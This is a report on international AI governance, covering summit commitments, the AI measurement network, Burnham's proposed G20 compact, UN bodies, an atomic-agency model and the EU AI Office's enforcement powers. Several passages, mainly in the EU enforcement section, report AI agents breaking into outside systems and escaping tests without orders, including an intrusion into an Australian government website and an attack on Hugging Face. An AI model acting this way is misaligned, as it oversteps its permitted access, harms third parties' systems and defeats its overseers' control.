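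The promise to publish is the easiest to check. METR lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories, and Nvidia and the coding company Magic joined later. xAI had only a draft at the deadline. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed at Seoul but are not on the list. So about three in five signatories kept this promise, including all the American companies usually counted as frontier developers.

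Nobody can give a similar figure for the promise to stop, because no company has announced that a model crossed an intolerable threshold. The promise is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026, under which the company might continue without adequate safeguards if it lacked a clear lead. The Seoul text set up no body to decide whether that policy was a breach. British lawmakers who accused Google of breaking its summit commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro could only write a letter.

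At Seoul, more than two dozen governments also promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, but they did not adopt any at that summit.

### Paris, Delhi and the network's new name

In February 2025, France named the next meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment, jobs and public-interest uses of AI. Vance told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement was not practical enough about global governance and covered too little on national security.

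India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, went further in this direction. Its themes were people, planet and progress, and more than 80 countries endorsed its declaration. Developers there promised to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. These promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages the models handle badly, but they don't address whether a developer should train or release a dangerous model.

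Many governments had good reasons to want the change of emphasis. A country without frontier developers can do little about an American company's training run, but it can worry about its own workers, languages and access to the technology. Most countries would probably have stopped attending summits that were only about catastrophe. But the change also meant that companies no longer faced a yearly meeting where somebody might ask what had happened to their safety promises.

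At Seoul, governments agreed to connect their national testing institutes, and a separate body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. Members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ. In one exercise, they tested agents in several languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

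In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American bodies had already dropped from their own names, and describes what the members do together. The change probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. If the American centre left, the network would lose the country where most frontier developers work. The network has no treaty, cannot inspect companies, and gives its members no additional access to models.

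### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has tried to put safety back on the agenda. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to him about AI systems that may soon build their successors with little human help. The institute published their letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

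The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
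4. The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the Manchester summit to 27–28 November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act.

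The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Trump, whose agreement would matter most, has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). Britain would be better placed to ask for compulsory incident reports and independent checks if its own law required both from frontier developers.

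At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, King Charles presented principles for human-centred AI written with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that the principles are not meant as a system of regulation.

### The United Nations and the US-China channel

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The Assembly asked them to inform policy without prescribing it and excluded military matters from their work. It scheduled the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

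The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach. The members cannot enter laboratories or demand test results, so they depend on what companies and national institutes publish about frontier models. But almost every country had a say in choosing them, so a government that distrusts an American or British assessment may listen to theirs.

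The United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers, have begun to talk directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Earlier talks led Xi and President Biden to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

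An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could be valuable even if they agree on nothing else. In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, though no one had ordered an attack. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for an act of the American state. A quick and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The channel would not let either country check what the other was training.

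### An atomic agency for AI

Several people have proposed an international body that could inspect AI projects. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The new body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed their systems. The following month António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

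The real IAEA, founded in 1957, has narrower powers than this proposal describes. Its inspectors mainly verify that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

1. A government declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it.
2. Inspectors visit, measure the material, take samples and compare the results with the plant's records. Cameras and seals keep watch between visits.
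3. The inspectors look for a shortfall large enough to matter. For plutonium the agency uses 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need.
4. If a country has accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice.
5. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA does not license reactors, and it reviews their safety only when countries invite it to. It also cannot physically stop a country from building a bomb. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The system has still given early warning of several weapons programmes, and no one has similar warning for AI.

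The first obstacle to copying nuclear inspection is that inspectors need something to count. Plutonium is hard to produce and easy to detect, whereas a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Supporters of an AI agency would count advanced chips instead, since very few companies can make them and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Counting chips would help inspectors identify where large training runs could take place. It would be less help in establishing what a data centre is computing, because the same chips can train a frontier model or serve millions of ordinary users. Inspectors would need a way to tell the difference without copying trade secrets, and no government has put one into use.

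A harder obstacle is getting the leading countries to accept inspection. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises exempted their own weapons and chose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency would be nearly pointless on those terms, because the most capable models come from the United States and China. Both would have to admit foreign inspectors to companies they regard as central to their military and economic strength. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to inspections of each other's missiles in 1987, but only after decades of nuclear crises and years of negotiation.

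The nuclear treaty also promised countries help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. An AI agency could offer poorer countries access to models and computing power, but companies already sell these, and Chinese companies give some away. Belfield proposes building in stages, with national regulation of frontier developers alongside the international agency. If he is right that the agency needs national regulators to work with, it will have to wait for the United States to create one.

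### Access without punishment

Defenders of the British institute argue that developers give it so much access because it cannot punish them. Developers lend it unreleased models and let it switch off their filters. A company's lawyers would hesitate to give the same access to an agency that could use the results to fine the company or forbid a launch.

Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could take away their licences. The reports have exposed dangers that inspectors would not have found.

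But developers' goodwill is weakest when the institute's findings matter most. If the institute said a model was too dangerous to release in any form, the developer could refuse to give it early access to the next one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe that the early access the institute relies on is already under threat, and that the institute should become useful in ways that don't depend on its relations with frontier developers.

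A legislature could also separate the right to see a model from the power to punish its developer. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, can subpoena evidence but cannot fine an airline. Labour's abandoned bill would have set up a similar arrangement, requiring developers to submit their models to the institute for testing but giving it no authority to block them. Companies might be less frank under compulsion, particularly if another agency could act on the results, but they could no longer withdraw the institute's access because they disliked its findings.

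## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office, in Brussels, can legally require a developer to provide access to a frontier model, while Britain's institute has to ask for it. The office can also fine the developer and take the model off the European market. It got its full powers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent dozens of requests for information, but it had not publicly ordered any company to change or withdraw a model.

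The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which created it in January 2024 and could reorganise it. Its powers are more secure than the office itself because they come from the AI Act of 2024, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments, acting together, can amend. But the office is not independent of the commissioners, who also handle the EU's trade relations with Washington and so, unlike a separate regulator, have reasons to hesitate before fining an American company.

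### Duties for general-purpose models

Most of the Act regulates particular uses of AI, with strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications. Regulating by use does not suit a model that people can use for almost anything, so general-purpose models have their own chapter. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

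Under Article 53, the developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the presumption of systemic risk in Article 51 applies. Under Article 52 a developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. Article 55 then adds four duties:

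- to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- to report serious incidents to the office "without undue delay", with possible remedies
- to protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion

The systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office can find that a developer did too little even if it followed its own framework, whereas Californian officials can only hold a developer to the framework it wrote.

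These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the office a report on each new model before releasing it, and usually bring in independent evaluators. It also agrees to file a first report on a serious incident within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten days for a death.

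*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

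Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that refuses has the same legal duties. A signatory can cite the code to show that it meets them, while Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade the office that its own methods are adequate. The Commission also takes a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore gives a company some predictability, but it also gives the office a detailed list of commitments to check.

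### From a request to a recall

The office can use increasingly strong measures against the developer of a general-purpose model.

1. Request for information (Article 91). The office asks for documents and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. Evaluation (Article 92). If the answers are insufficient, or the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts.
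3. Request for measures (Article 93). The Commission can tell the developer to meet its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can also tell the developer to reduce that risk.
4. Restriction, withdrawal or recall (also Article 93). The developer must limit the model's availability in the EU or remove it from the market.
5. Fine (Article 101). The Commission can punish a breach of the duties, a misleading answer, a refusal to give access or a failure to carry out the measures it requested.

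The second step goes further than anything the American or British testers can insist on. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights and for access to the computers that host it. This may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI have much narrower access.

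The same regulation contains the office's nearest equivalent to a power to block a release. If a model threatens serious harm to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can issue an urgent interim order keeping it off the market. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and it can act before opening formal proceedings. The order would apply only in the EU, so the developer could still train the model and sell it in America.

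The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request to reduce a risk up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. For turnovers below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which would be 15% of revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission must keep a fine proportionate and may set it far below the maximum.

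The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the evidence against it. It can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks ordering a company to stop using a system until it can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. That is plausible for a developer with many European customers.

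### What the Omnibus delayed

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed part of the Act in 2026, but not the chapter on frontier models. The rules for most high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

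The duties of frontier model developers such as OpenAI and Google stayed in force, and the office's enforcement powers took effect on the original date. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Enforcement so far

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. At that point, in late July 2026, the office could not yet compel anyone to answer.

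The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked leading developers how they secure their models, let outsiders evaluate them and monitor their use after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives 24 August, which is probably right because his firm represents model developers before the office.

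It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply with a request, and Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. But Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request and risks a fine only for a false or misleading answer. A court may have to settle whether a model developer could also decline to answer.

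In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in which its models escaped a test in May and used RubyGems, a site where programmers share software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

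The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in that mainly exposes passwords and code does not obviously fit. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. California's law has much the same weakness. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

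The office then turned to the break-ins themselves. In October, Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how each developer had changed its risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that each company received two requests and that their replies arrived on 24 November.

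Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests and said that officials were assessing the replies. Formal proceedings are the stage that can lead to a fine, but the Commission can use its investigative powers before opening them.

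Both companies' agents broke into outside systems in the summer, before the Commission gained the power to punish developers on 2 August. Developers' duties already applied, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that nobody could punish at the time. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission found that the companies had still not improved their risk assessments after August.

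### Models that stay inside a company

A more basic dispute is whether the office can act on a model that nobody outside the company can use. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it ties the rules for general-purpose models to companies that place them on the EU market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act product legislation and sees no consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say that current rules do not cover testing and leave Europeans "unprotected".

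The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model's retirement. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

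The Act supports this reading. Article 55 expressly mentions risks that arise from a model's development, and under Article 52 a developer may have to notify the Commission while still training a model. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes further. It exempts ordinary models used for purely internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

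The Commission's case is fairly strong when a company tests a model and then sells it in Europe. Officials can treat poor precautions during the test as part of an inadequate risk assessment for the product, and Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory. The case is much weaker when an American company uses a model only in its California offices, perhaps to write code for its successor, and never sells it. The office could ask about such a model, and a company with other products in Europe might well answer. But an order to withdraw the model from the European market would probably achieve little, because the company never offered it there.

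Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points to a similar problem with recalls in general, since a company can respond by shutting down one model and using another. He suggests that regulators could instead require companies to change how they work, such as by cutting agents off from the internet until they have fixed a safety problem. Such a restriction would have been more useful in July than any recall, but the Commission would first have to establish that the Act lets it impose one on a test.

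### Governments, companies and Washington

Member states were among the first to try to weaken these rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer to protect, Mistral, and Germany had another, Aleph Alpha. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and asked for a pause.

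In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the rules on both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Most of the relief they got came from the Omnibus. Governments and companies seem to have influenced the Commission a good deal on uses of AI, where thousands of European firms have something to lose, but much less on frontier models, where almost all the affected developers are foreign.

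Those foreign developers have the backing of a powerful government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". An anonymous EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology.

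US export controls can also delay the EU's inspections. AFP reported that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the United States imposed such controls, and an official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission can order a company to hand over a model's weights, but if US law forbids the company to export them, it would have to violate either the order or US law.

### Too heavy or too weak

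Critics who call the Act a burden on European business point partly to fixed costs. Documentation, evaluations and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the small developer has less revenue to pay for them. Europe has very few developers near the frontier, so it could lose much of its own AI capacity if the rules slow Mistral. European customers may also wait longer for American products. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its multimodal models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, though its complaint then was mostly about data protection.

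These costs are easier to show for high-risk uses than for frontier models. Few European companies train a model above 10^25 operations, and Mistral signed the code. Many more build products on somebody else's model, and the Act helps them by entitling them to information about it. They can also complain to the Commission under Article 89 if they suspect the model's developer has broken the rules. Not all smaller technology firms want a less active regulator. Their trade body, the Digital SME Alliance, complained in July that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence".

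The opposite criticism is that the office is too small and too cautious. Before August it had over 140 staff, just over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that 38 more people would join, but in October AFP put the total at about 125. The sources may be counting different groups of employees. By any of these figures, the safety unit is much smaller than Britain's institute, which has more than 100 technical staff even though it cannot fine anyone. Benifei said the office has far too few people for the risks and called for more political backing and operational independence.

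A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. A simple majority of the panel can send the office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to an evaluation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations.

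Conflicts of interest will limit whom the Commission can appoint as evaluators. Before appointing one, it must consider any contract the candidate has had with a developer in the previous twelve months. Marius Hobbhahn, who sits on the panel, runs Apollo Research, whose staff are now embedded at OpenAI. Many other people who know frontier models well would have similar ties to developers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported that the Commission is building its own secure facilities for testing the most advanced models.

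The office's record is too short to prove that it is timid. It asked its first formal questions within a month of gaining its powers, and if it issued a recall on thin evidence, it could lose in court and weaken every later order. But the duties had already applied for a year before August, which gave it time to prepare. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Commission will have opened its first formal proceedings, against two of the companies that signed its code, by the time those six months end in early February 2027.
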